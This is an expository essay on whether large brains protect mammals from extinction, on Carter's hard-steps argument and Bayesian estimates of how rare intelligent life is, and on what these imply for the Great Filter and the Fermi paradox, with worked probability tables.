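Large brains seem to have protected carnivores over 40 million years and large mammals during the last ice age, but mammals with larger brains tend to be at greater risk of extinction today. In the University of Gothenburg's *Smarter birds divide into new species more often*, Ferran Sayol warns that the past success of big-brained birds "might no longer be true" in the current crisis.

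**The kind of threat.** Intelligence may help animals cope with a changed habitat but not with being hunted. The bird evidence supports this quite well. For mammals, *Generalized Drivers in the Mammalian Endangerment Process* (González-Suárez and Revilla, 2014) found two main combinations of threats. Large, widespread species face habitat change as well as hunting or other direct exploitation, while small species with narrow ranges face habitat change alone. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues analysed the two sets of species separately. In the table below, positive estimates mean more danger, and standard errors are in brackets.

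| Trait | 228 exploited species | 40 species with habitat change only |
|---|---|---|
| Longer pregnancy | 0.83 (0.38) | −0.92 (0.59) |
| Later weaning | 0.64 (0.30) | 0.46 (0.62) |
| Higher population density | −0.13 (0.09) | −0.05 (0.20) |
| Larger body | 0.42 (0.34) | −0.95 (0.84) |
| Larger brain | −0.91 (0.57) | 0.74 (1.30) |

Among exploited species, slow breeding clearly raised the risk. The direct effect of a larger brain appeared protective, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A protective effect would make sense if clever animals were better at avoiding hunters but bred too slowly to benefit. Among species with habitat change only, no effect was significant. Only 11 of these 40 species were threatened, so the comparison provides almost no evidence on whether intelligence helps mammals in changed habitats. The explanation holds for birds but remains untested for mammals.

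Susanne Shultz, who did not work on the path analysis, doubts that the distinction can help most threatened mammals, because they face both exploitation and habitat loss. In Inside Science's *Big Brains Help Humans, May Spell Bad News For Other Mammals* (2016), she says that small, fragmented populations are extremely vulnerable and that "no amount of clever thinking" can get them out of that situation.

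The speed of change can explain the reversal only if change in the past few centuries has been much faster than at the end of the last ice age and has left animals too little time even to learn. Over most of the past 40 million years, environments usually changed slowly enough for slow breeders to recover between bad periods, whereas today a forest can disappear within one ape's lifetime. But fast change should also make intelligence more valuable, because an animal can learn within its lifetime, while genetic adaptation takes many generations. Larger-brained mammals also survived the end of the last ice age better, even though most of the warming happened between 16,000 and 12,000 years ago, which was fast.

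Past extinctions may have removed the species most at risk, leaving a misleading sample. Suppose there were once 100 large-brained and 100 small-brained species, and an earlier wave of extinction killed 10 large-brained and 50 small-brained ones. If 30 of the 90 surviving large-brained species and 10 of the 50 surviving small-brained ones are now threatened, the rates are 33 and 20 percent, and large brains look harmful. Over the whole period, though, 40 large-brained and 60 small-brained species have died out or become threatened.

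Abelson proposed this kind of filter for body size. In North America, large species now seem no more endangered than small ones, because many of the large ones either died out long ago or have recovered under protection. The filter is a weaker explanation for brain size, because the modern link between large brains and endangerment is strongest in small mammals, which the ice age extinctions mostly spared. The smallest extinct species in Dembitzer's data weighed 11 kg. Small carnivores also benefited most from large brains in the fossil record, so the effect of large brains on survival seems to have reversed in animals that the filter hardly affected.

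Abelson thinks that people have "completely changed the landscape of extinction" and overwhelmed whatever advantage a large brain used to give. Humans and their ancestors may also have affected extinctions long before the modern crisis. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* found that the extinction rate rose sharply over time for carnivores over 21 kg but did not change for smaller ones. The rise matched the growth of hominin brains, which supports the idea that hominins were responsible, perhaps by competing for prey. But it matched the loss of forest equally well, and brain growth and forest loss changed so closely together that the study could not separate their effects.

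For human pressure to explain the reversal, the type of pressure would have to matter, because humans were probably involved in the ice age extinctions too, and large brains seem to have helped then. A mammal can learn to avoid people with spears, but guns, ploughs and roads are harder to learn to avoid and kill faster than a slow breeder can replace its losses. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the ice age advantage being real and not a result of where the small-brained groups happened to live.

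**Gaps in the data.** The fossil studies count actual extinctions, while the modern ones use the Red List, which grades the risk of future extinction. The path analysis included no extinct species. The samples also differ. Of the 123 rodents in the path analysis, 117 were in the safest category, so the team could not separately test rodents, the largest order of mammals. Primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals were over-represented, and bats were under-represented. Abelson's results changed direction between 2012 and 2013, which shows how much such choices can matter.

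The indirect effect through slow breeding is the modern finding least likely to depend on these choices. It appeared in all three orders the team could test separately, and it fits the evidence that larger-brained primates mature late and have few young. Whether intelligence still protects mammals directly is uncertain. Testing this would require a single model of extinct and living species that includes hunting, habitat loss and continent as well as brain size.

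## What the timing of human evolution implies

A lineage can last only as long as its planet stays habitable. Earth has been habitable for about 4.3 billion years. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in one to two billion years Earth will probably be too hot for animals or have too little carbon dioxide for plants. Humans therefore appeared late in Earth's habitable period. The physicist Brandon Carter took this as evidence that species like ours are extremely rare.

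### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the time life on Earth took to produce a scientific civilization, about 4 billion years, with the total time the Sun will burn steadily, about 10 billion years. The two periods are similar in length, although nothing obvious connects them. Evolution depends on mutation and natural selection, while the Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear physics, so one period could easily have been a thousand times longer than the other.

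Carter considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilization on a planet like Earth. If the average were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared early, but they did not. If it were about the same, the match would be a coincidence, which Carter thought implausible. If it were far longer, most planets would run out of time before a civilization appeared, but a few would be lucky, and observers would exist only on those few (an observer selection effect). Civilizations on the lucky planets would mostly appear after a good part of the available time had passed, as happened on Earth, so Carter chose this last explanation.

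The argument assumes that nothing delayed evolution. Carter dismissed a long delay because it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for one. The main objection is that Earth's history provides several reasons.

### The hard-step formula

A hard step is an evolutionary change so improbable that its average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If the average wait is W, the chance that the step happens by time t is 1 − e^(−t/W), which is very close to t/W when W is much longer than t. For n hard steps the chances multiply, so

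chance that all n steps are finished by time t ≈ constant × t^n

The constant depends on how hard the steps are and whether they have to come in a fixed order. Now consider only the planets that finish all n steps before their habitable window, of length T, closes. By time t, a share (t/T)^n of them have finished, and the constant has cancelled out. Their average finishing time is

∫₀ᵀ t × (n t^(n−1) / T^n) dt = nT/(n+1)

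which leaves T/(n+1) before the window closes. If the steps have to come in order, they are also evenly spaced on average, with a gap of T/(n+1) between one and the next.

Carl Shulman, who has written on observer selection effects, illustrates this with locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. By the formula, they take about ten minutes per lock and have ten minutes left over, whether a lock normally takes ten hours or a thousand.

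If the evolution of intelligence required five steps that each took 50 billion years on average, about one planet in 10 million would complete them all in 5.3 billion years. If each step took 500 billion years, only about one in a trillion would. On the successful planets, civilizations would appear at about the same time in both cases. The timing of human evolution can therefore be evidence that some steps were hard, but we cannot use it to work out how hard they were.

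### How many hard steps?

Rearranging the formula gives a simple estimate:

n = time used ÷ time left

In 1983 the Sun seemed to be about halfway through its useful life, which implies one hard step. Carter allowed for two, and suggested they were the origin of the genetic code and the last advance in brain development. He was surprised that there were so few, because the fossil record seemed to show a long series of advances on the way to humans. He considered that many of these advances, such as the placenta, might be unnecessary for civilization, or that Earth might become uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun's lifetime implied.

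Climate models later supported the earlier end date. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter put the time left at about 1 billion years and raised his estimate to five steps, or six if life began on Mars. The six were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, animals and humans.

The estimated number of steps depends heavily on when the window ends. If the window is 5.3 billion years long, with 1.0 billion left, the estimate is 4.3 ÷ 1.0, or 4.3 steps. If it is 6.0 billion years long, with 1.7 billion left, the estimate is 4.3 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.5. Both end dates are within the range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now that Mills and colleagues cite from recent models.

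| Time left (billion years) | Window (billion years) | Estimated hard steps | Steps at which this much time left becomes unlikely (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | about 18 |
| 1.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | about 14 |
| 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 | about 9 |
| 5.0 (close to Carter's 1983 figure) | 9.3 | 0.9 | about 4 |

Even if we knew when Earth will become uninhabitable, a single planet would give only a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. If there were only one, 19 percent of the planets where intelligence evolves would have 1.0 billion years or less left of a 5.3-billion-year habitable period when it appeared. The dates are therefore compatible with anything from one hard step to more than a dozen.

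### Hard steps since the first brains

The same mathematics puts a tighter limit on the number of recent hard steps. Animals with brains have existed for about 600 million years. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.0 billion years, the window for steps after the first brains is 1.6 billion years long. Suppose k hard steps lay between the first brains and humans. If a planet completes all k steps within that window, the chance that it does so in the first 600 million years is (0.6/1.6)^k, which is 38 percent for one step, 14 percent for two and 5 percent for three. If Earth instead stays habitable for another 1.7 billion years, the figures are 26, 7 and 2 percent.

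One hard step therefore fits the timing easily, two fit poorly and three are unlikely. If there was one, the most likely candidate is cumulative culture, since complex cognition evolved several times. But even that is doubtful, because humans appeared within about 100 million years of the first animals with complex cognition. The earlier estimate of an 8 percent chance of this happening so quickly assumed 1.2 billion years left. With 1.0 billion left, the window is 1.1 billion years, and the chance is about 9 percent for one hard step and 0.8 percent for two.

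These figures assume that a step has the same chance of happening in any million years once the previous one is complete. Complex cognition does not seem to fit, because its origins cluster in the last 100 million years or so. This suggests that the rate has risen, perhaps because there were more lineages or because the environment changed.

If the rate of a step rises over time, even an easy step would come late, because there was little chance of it happening earlier. A hard step would come later still, close to the end of the window. If the chance of a hard step doubled every 50 million years until the window closed, planets where it happened would have only about 72 million years left on average. The chance of having a billion years left would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If the rate of becoming technological has been rising like this and will continue to, the time we have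 left is strong evidence that the step was not hard. If the rate levels off, the evidence is weaker and the figures move back towards those for a constant rate.

### Two Bayesian estimates

Carter's formula estimates how many steps there were by assuming they were hard, whereas later researchers chose the steps first and estimated how hard each one was. They used Bayesian analysis, which assigns a starting probability to each possible answer, called the prior, and then shifts probability towards the answers that fit the data best.

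In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues analysed the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They let the average wait for each transition range from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years and gave each tenfold range equal prior probability. To correct for observer selection, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable.

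In a model of the evolution of life, complex cells and intelligence, with a window of 5.2 billion years, the prior put 27 percent probability on rates that gave intelligence at least a 1 percent chance of evolving in time. The posterior put only 0.2 percent on those rates, and more than 90 percent on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. Adding sexual reproduction to the model lowered the 0.2 percent to 0.03 percent.

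The fossil dates support only part of this conclusion. They count strongly against very short waits, but they fit an average wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10^10 billion. The belief in extreme rarity comes mostly from the prior, which allowed such long waits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that with a maximum wait of 40 billion years, 10 percent of the final belief in the three-step model would be in rates that gave intelligence more than a 10 percent chance. They consider such a low maximum unreasonable because some transitions may require a rare combination of many separate changes. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, had found that the prior also dominates the estimate for the origin of life.

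Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, got a much milder result with a different prior. He estimated the fraction of cases in which life and intelligence would appear if Earth's history were rerun many times. He assumed that Earth's habitable window lasts 5.3 billion years, of which 0.9 billion remain. His prior gave equal weight to fractions above and below one half, with more weight near 0 and 1 than in between.

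The dates favoured a quick origin of life over a slow one by at least 2.8 to 1, or 8.7 to 1 if disputed chemical traces in 4.1-billion-year-old crystals come from living things. For intelligence, the dates favoured a process that rarely succeeds, compared with the full range of possibilities, by only about 3 to 2, which Kipping calls a weak preference.

The priors explain most of the difference between the two studies. Before any data, Kipping's prior gives a 6 percent chance that intelligence appears in fewer than 1 percent of reruns, and less than one chance in a million that it appears in fewer than one in a trillion. The prior of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives corresponding chances of 58 and 34 percent for two transitions together. The studies use nearly the same data, which are too weak to bring their estimates together.

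Both studies treat intelligence as a single transition that happened once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a second independent case of any transition would rule out extremely long waits for it, as the 40 or more origins of multicellularity do. Complex cognition also evolved independently in crows and octopuses, so a very long wait is still possible only for later steps in the evolution of human intelligence.

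They also acknowledge that their result depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should give more weight to theories on which there are more observers, which would favour fast transitions and reverse the result. They do not adopt this assumption because it would also support almost any theory that proposes a large enough population, however odd.

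### Evolution held up by the environment

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They offer their account as a testable alternative to the hard-step model and do not claim to have disproved it.

First, the candidate steps may not have been improbable. To identify hard steps, researchers usually look for events that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. But an event can seem unique because other cases died out without leaving recognizable fossils. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that apparently unique innovations were more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, when the evidence is poorest. Some puzzling fossils of early complex cells may even come from lineages that arose in separate mergers of bacteria and their relatives and left no living descendants. An event can also be unique because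 the first success prevented others (pre-emption).

The second part is that humans could not have appeared much earlier, mainly because there was too little oxygen.

| Step | Oxygen needed (% of today's level) | When the air reliably had it | When the step happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4 | by about 2.2 billion years ago | by 1.9–1.6 billion years ago |
| Animals | roughly 0.1–1 | disputed | about 0.6 billion years ago |
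| Humans | 53–59 | 0.42–0.40 billion years ago | within the last million years |

On these figures, people could not have lived permanently on Earth until about 400 million years ago, 91 percent of the way through its history so far. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.0 billion years, humans appeared 29 percent of the way through the period when they could have lived here, which is not late. Other conditions may have delayed the earlier steps. Some evidence suggests that the oceans were hotter than 70°C more than 2.5 billion years ago, which is about the limit for the bacteria that produce oxygen, although many climate models estimate much cooler oceans.

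The third part is that the environmental changes were themselves likely. Once bacteria began producing oxygen, it may have built up in the air within about 100,000 years or over hundreds of millions of years, but either way it may only have needed time. Mills and colleagues admit that if the rise in oxygen depended on luck, there would still be hard steps, but geological instead of biological ones. Some planets may also start with the wrong mass, composition or orbit and never accumulate enough oxygen.

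Oxygen explains the timing of human evolution better than it explains when complex cells or animals appeared. Complex cells appeared at least 300 million years after the air had enough oxygen for them, and some estimates suggest that animals also appeared hundreds of millions of years after there was enough for them. In those cases something else must have caused the delay, possibly a hard step.

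Carter had already replied to an earlier version of the oxygen argument. He agreed that if the time available for the hard steps began less than a billion years ago, when there was enough oxygen for large animals, only one or two steps would fit. But he thought the oxygen was itself a result of evolution, because photosynthesis produced it and more advanced organisms helped it build up by burying carbon. If so, the timing of the rise in oxygen would reflect the timing of hard steps in biology.

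Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which two transitions became possible only when oxygen was high enough. Fast transitions became more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. This does not refute Mills and colleagues, because most of that probability comes from the same very wide prior. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (Sandora, 2019) found that several oxygen scenarios can explain why humans appeared near the end of Earth's habitable period.

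The original coincidence remains, however. Oxygen took about 4 billion years to reach nearly modern levels, and the Sun limits Earth's habitable lifetime to 5 or 6 billion years. Even if geology and slow chemical change controlled the oxygen, it is unclear why this should take about as long as Earth stays habitable. Mills and colleagues say that no one knows whether Earth's pace was fast, slow or typical.

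### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, the economist who developed the idea of the Great Filter, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes four ways a planet can get from one stage to the next. It may have to wait for conditions to change, or for a process of roughly fixed length to finish. In a hard step, it has repeated chances at a rare success. Or it may have only one chance, such as forming with the right composition, and never reach the next stage if that fails.

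Hanson grants that waiting for the right environmental conditions could explain any one of the major changes in Earth's history, but argues that it does not explain the overall pattern. The changes are roughly evenly spaced, and the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both, but both would be coincidences if environmental delays set the timing.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. For five hard steps in 5.3 billion years, the model predicts a similar average gap of 0.88 billion but a standard deviation of about 0.75 billion, so the real gaps are more regular than predicted. One likely reason is that researchers use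 even spacing as a test when they choose candidates, so the list is partly selected to fit.

The match between the typical gap and the time left is better evidence because researchers estimate the time left separately, from climate models. But the match also depends on the end date. A gap of 0.84 billion years is close to an estimate of 1.0 billion years left, but less than half of an estimate of 1.9 billion.

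Hanson's other objection is that the universe appears to contain no visible civilizations. If most Earth-like planets pass through every stage up to ours, something else has to explain this absence. The draft he criticized gave no explanation, and he thought the most plausible one without hard steps was a single chance that was very unlikely to succeed.

The version published in *Science Advances* in February 2025 describes the Great Filter as an unlikely step or set of steps, after Hanson complained that the draft had reduced his idea to a single step. It no longer calls the filter "dubiously justified", and it now discusses single-chance conditions such as a planet's mass and orbit. Hanson was not satisfied, because the paper still says that signs of technology should be common on old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps. Planets like ours would then be common, and the obstacle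 would have to lie in our future.

### What would settle it

Telescopes may soon be able to test some of these claims by measuring the gases around rocky exoplanets. Mills and colleagues set out what each view predicts. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on Earth-like planets. If the hard step is oxygen-producing photosynthesis, many planets should have simple life but few should have oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, simple life and oxygen-rich air should both be common, and older planets should usually have more oxygen. Finding many oxygen-rich planets would count against most hard-step accounts, but it would not rule out a later hard step, such as the origin of complex cells.

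Red dwarfs are small stars that can last about a trillion years, so their planets would have roughly 200 times as long as Earth to complete any hard steps. By the t^n rule, such a planet would be about 40,000 times as likely as Earth to complete two steps and more than a billion times as likely to complete four. If red dwarf planets were as suitable for life as Earth, nearly all civilizations would be on them, and it would be surprising that we are not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that these planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable. If astronomers find that complex life could do well there, the case for several hard steps will be much weaker.

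Better dates for the rise of oxygen on Earth would help test the environmental account. If complex cells and animals each appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them, that would support it. If there was enough oxygen for animals 800 million years before they appeared, the account would need another cause for the delay. Fossils or chemical traces of a second, extinct group of complex cells would show that such cells evolved more than once.

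Finding life that arose independently of ours, on Mars for example, would be the clearest evidence of how easily life begins. Spiegel and Turner conclude that one such case would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues expect any life on Mars to share an ancestor with life on Earth, so a separate origin there would count against their model. A separate origin would not show how hard the later steps toward intelligence were.

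## What the record means for the Great Filter

Astronomers see no sign that a technological species has ever spread across the galaxy. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) bases an argument about the human future on this absence. The evidence on animal intelligence matters to that argument because each step that turns out to be easy makes it likelier that the obstacle to such expansion lies somewhere else, possibly ahead of us.

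### The argument from an empty sky

Life on Earth has spread into nearly every habitat it could reach, and a few individuals can colonize a new one even if the rest stay behind. Hanson therefore expects some descendants of a technological species to eventually attempt travel between stars, if it is possible. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) describes probes that could land on a planet or asteroid, build copies of themselves from local materials and send them onward. He estimates that such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or within about 20 million at a hundredth. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so even civilizations that collapsed and recovered many times could have reached us by now.

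Such an expansion should be visible, because colonists would probably take asteroids apart or surround stars with solar collectors. But ordinary physics explains the stars and galaxies we see. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

Hanson lists nine steps to a visible expansion: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilization like ours, and colonization. Nobody in the observable universe, which has about 10²² stars, seems to have completed all nine. Hanson concludes that at least one step must be much less likely than it looks, even though biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step happened and optimists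 about technology have plausible accounts of the last one.

Hanson's illustration has eleven obstacles, and a typical planet has a 1 percent chance of getting past each. Nine are biological, one is having a suitable star system, and the last is avoiding self-destruction. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, multiply these chances to get 10⁻²², or about one success in the observable universe. Nine hard biological steps is probably too many. Hanson noted that his model implied Earth would become uninhabitable in only about 0.3 billion years, but current climate models put that at least a billion years away.

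The illustration also shows that it matters little whether most of the filter is behind us. Ten of the eleven obstacles are in the past, but the remaining one still gives us a 99 percent chance of failure. Bostrom likewise warns that there could be very improbable steps both behind us and ahead.

### How clever animals shift the odds

Suppose, for simplicity, that almost all of the filter is in one place. Give a third of the probability to early life (everything up to the first animals), a third to the step from animals to a technological species, and a third to our future. Complex cognition evolved separately about six to eight times. Suppose that this many origins has a probability of 0.2 if the middle step is the filter and 0.6 if it is not. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100 percent, gives:

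| Where the filter is | Before | Probability of many origins | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life | 33% | 0.6 | 43% |
| From animals to a technological species | 33% | 0.2 | 14% |
| Our future | 33% | 0.6 | 43% |

The evidence that crows and octopuses are intelligent makes an early filter and a future filter more likely by the same amount, so we cannot use evidence about animals to distinguish between the two.

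The figure of 0.2 hides an important assumption, because the middle step has two parts. If complex cognition were itself the filter, with odds of one in many millions, it would almost certainly not have evolved in several other lineages, so the probability of many origins would be close to zero. If the filter is instead the last stretch, from complex cognition to cumulative technology, many origins are as likely as they would be with the filter anywhere else, or 0.6. An average of 0.2 therefore means putting one third of the middle step's probability on the last stretch. Other choices give different results:

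| Share of the middle step's probability on the last stretch | Early life | Middle step | Our future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One third | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Half | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The update is zero in the bottom row. Simpson and Mayr would have chosen something close to this row, because they based their case for human uniqueness on technology, not on the intelligence of ravens or porpoises.

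The starting probabilities matter even more. Someone who starts with 80 percent on early life and 10 percent each on the middle step and the future, and uses the one-third share, ends with 86, 4 and 11 percent. The evidence now raises the risk ahead by less than one percentage point, compared with ten in the first example.

Only evidence about the last stretch can change the bottom row. Bostrom suggests two signs that a step was very improbable: it happened only once, and it happened long after its prerequisites were in place. Cumulative technology shows the first sign but probably not the second, because it appeared within about 100 million years of the first animals with complex cognition. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a constant chance of success and a window of 1.3 billion years, such an early date was about eight times as likely if the last stretch is fairly easy as if it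 is very improbable. Applying that ratio to the bottom row gives a 6 percent chance that the filter is in the last stretch, and 47 percent each for early life and the future.

### Before animals, or at language

Mussini accepts that the step from animals to a technological species is fairly easy and puts the bottleneck earlier, at the origin of life, complex cells or sexual reproduction. On this view, finding any animal beyond Earth would imply that technological species are widespread. Our failure to detect any would then be much harder to explain, and one of the few places left for the filter would be the future. The case for an early filter has to rest on evidence about the early steps, such as the single known origin of complex cells, because Mussini's argument alone gives no reason to place the filter there rather than in the future.

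Prokopenko and colleagues place the filter at two thresholds, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Neither is on Hanson's list. The proposal fits the animal record well, since several lineages became clever but only one developed language. It also belongs in the bottom row of the table, where the number of clever lineages has no effect.

However, explaining why a step is difficult does not show that it is difficult enough to be the Great Filter. If a clever lineage took 200 million years on average to cross the language threshold, that would explain why Earth has only one technological species, but not why the rest of the galaxy has none.

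In 1998, Hanson noted that brains grew in both birds and mammals after the dinosaurs died out. He reasoned that if large brains were the last hard step, it must have come before the two groups split, about 300 million years ago. He also considered that the last hard step might instead have been a potential for language that mammals had and birds lacked. Octopuses count against the first idea, because they became clever without descending from the common ancestor of birds and mammals.

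### What if every factor is uncertain?

Failing to find alien civilizations is surprising only to someone who was confident of finding them. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this confidence comes from multiplying single best guesses in the Drake equation, which treats each guess as certain.

They illustrate this with an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in the galaxy, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations because a minority of the simulated galaxies are crowded.

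"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" combines ranges for all seven factors in the Drake equation to estimate the number of civilizations in our galaxy. The widest range by far, some 200 orders of magnitude, is for the rate at which life originates. A range this wide can arise if the first self-copying molecule formed by chance. There are about 10²⁴ possible RNA chains of 40 units and about 10⁶⁰ of 100 units, so even modest uncertainty about the length needed makes the waiting time enormously uncertain.

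"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The low ends are based only on the failure to find signals from nearby stars, and the high ends on the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

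The evidence from animals barely affects Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They let the chance that life leads to intelligence vary only between 0.001 and 1, a much narrower range than the one they used for the origin of life. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone was still 41 percent. Being alone would therefore be unsurprising even if life always led to intelligence.

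They also conclude that the empty sky is only weak evidence about our future. The expected number of civilizations is a product of several factors, and seeing none mostly lowers the estimate of the factor that could plausibly have been smallest. In their model, the typical estimate for the origin of life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the estimate for how long civilizations last fell by at most about half. They say this would change if the uncertainty about past steps covered fewer than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilization becomes detectable were extremely uncertain.

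This is the best reply to Hanson's pessimism, but it doesn't remove the filter. It makes the origin of life the leading candidate because we understand that step least. A better understanding of how life began could narrow the range of estimates for how likely it was, and make a filter in our future seem more likely.

### Would anyone expand?

The filter has to be enormous only if technological species can and do spread. If nobody at *n* stars has done a particular thing, we can be about 95 percent confident that the chance of it happening at any one star is below 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to three assumptions about what the most capable species can do.

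| What the most capable species do | Stars that would have shown it | Upper limit on the chance per star |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between galaxies | about 10²² | 3 in 10²² |
| Spread only within their own galaxy | about 10¹¹ | 3 in 10¹¹ |
| Stay at home and send signals | 1,000, for example | 3 in 1,000 |

If no civilization leaves home, we hardly need a filter to explain the empty sky. Some critics of the Great Filter say the search has barely begun, and they are right about the bottom row. For the other two rows, Wilman and colleagues are right to reply that a colonization explosion would be obvious without any search.

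Much therefore depends on whether civilizations normally expand. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) lists possible barriers, including the technology and cost of interstellar travel, the difficulty of governing over long periods, and genetic decline in small colonies. It also cites models in which civilizations settle much of the galaxy but leave some planets, including Earth, untouched. Wilman and colleagues add that growth in energy use could reach limits within a few centuries.

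The usual answer is that a barrier has to stop everyone. A preference for staying at home would have to be universal and last for millions of years, since a single exception would fill the galaxy. Hanson finds it implausible that every civilization would make that choice, and his argument is convincing. Physical barriers are different because they apply to everyone, whatever each civilization chooses. If interstellar travel is impossible, the filter lies ahead of us but need not kill anyone. The 43 percent that the worked example assigns to the future is therefore not a 43 percent chance of extinction.

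### Reasoning from our own existence

Some ways of reasoning about observers favour a future filter much more strongly than any evidence from animals does. Suppose that on one theory, only one of the galaxy's 100 billion stars produces a civilization like ours, which later expands. On another, one star in 1,000 produces one, but none of these civilizations ever expands. Both theories fit the empty sky we see, but the second has 100 million civilizations at our stage. The self-indication assumption favours theories with more observers like us, so it raises the odds of the second theory relative to the first by a factor of about 100 million. The evidence from crows and octopuses changes the odds by only a factor of three.

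This argument comes from Katja Grace's thesis. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reprints the abstract. Grace applied three rival principles for reasoning about observers to the Great Filter. All three implied a higher risk of extinction than people would otherwise expect, though one gave different results for some parameters. Grace adds that the principles are contentious and at most one can be correct. Hanson, who had argued for the self-indication assumption himself, accepted the conclusion in *Very Bad News*.

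*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that the assumption's bias toward huge populations, which put off Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, can also count against Grace's conclusion. If an expanding civilization could run simulations containing vast numbers of people like us, the assumption should favour that possibility over an early end. Philosophers have not settled which principle is right, so Grace's argument is a reason to take a future filter seriously but a poor basis for estimating how likely one is.

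### Natural and self-made threats

The fossil record offers little reassurance about a future filter. Larger-brained carnivores and ice age mammals seem to have survived better than others, but they faced drought, cold, competitors and hunters, and Bostrom argues that natural disasters are poor candidates for such a filter. Asteroids and giant eruptions strike at random, so some civilizations would escape them and expand. Even a disaster that destroyed 99 percent of civilizations would account for only one of the eleven obstacles in Hanson's illustration. The main exception would be an event that sterilized much of a galaxy at once. Wilman and colleagues suggest that gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars) might do this. If such bursts were more common in the past, every civilization may be young, and the sky could be empty without any filter ahead.

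A filter in our future would have to stop almost every civilization. Bostrom thinks the likeliest kind is a technology that nearly all advanced civilizations discover and that nearly always destroys them. Proposed candidates include weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. The carnivores and apes in the fossil record never faced a danger created by their own inventions. A larger brain may help a species manage such a danger, but it also makes the danger possible, and the fossil record contains no cases from which to estimate which effect is larger. The evidence that large brains protect against natural threats therefore lowers a risk that was already a weak candidate for the filter, but it doesn't change the likelihood of the stronger, technological candidates.

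### What searches could settle

Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless, because life that arose there independently would show that the early steps are easy. The worked example, which ended with 43 percent on early life, 14 percent on the middle step and 43 percent on the future, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose half of the early-life share is for the origin of life and half is for later steps up to the first animals. Finding independent bacteria on Mars would remove the origin-of-life half and raise the future's share to 55 percent. If the discovery were independent animals, the whole early-life share would go and the future's share would rise to 75 percent.

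Planets around other stars offer a much larger sample. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate how many a telescope must examine to limit the share with some feature:

number of planets = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share)

For 95 percent confidence and a share of 5 percent, this gives 58 planets, or about 60. LUVOIR, a 15-metre space telescope NASA was then studying, could have examined roughly that many rocky planets. If none of the 60 showed signs of life, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of similar planets have detectable life.

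Searching the same planets for technology as well would extend the tests that Mills and colleagues proposed for simple life and oxygen:

| Life | Technology | Likely place of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | none found | at or near the origin of life |
| Simple life common, oxygen-rich planets rare | none found | between the first cells and a complex biosphere |
| Oxygen-rich planets common | none found | close to us, in the recent past or the near future |
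| Common | common | behind us, or there is no filter |

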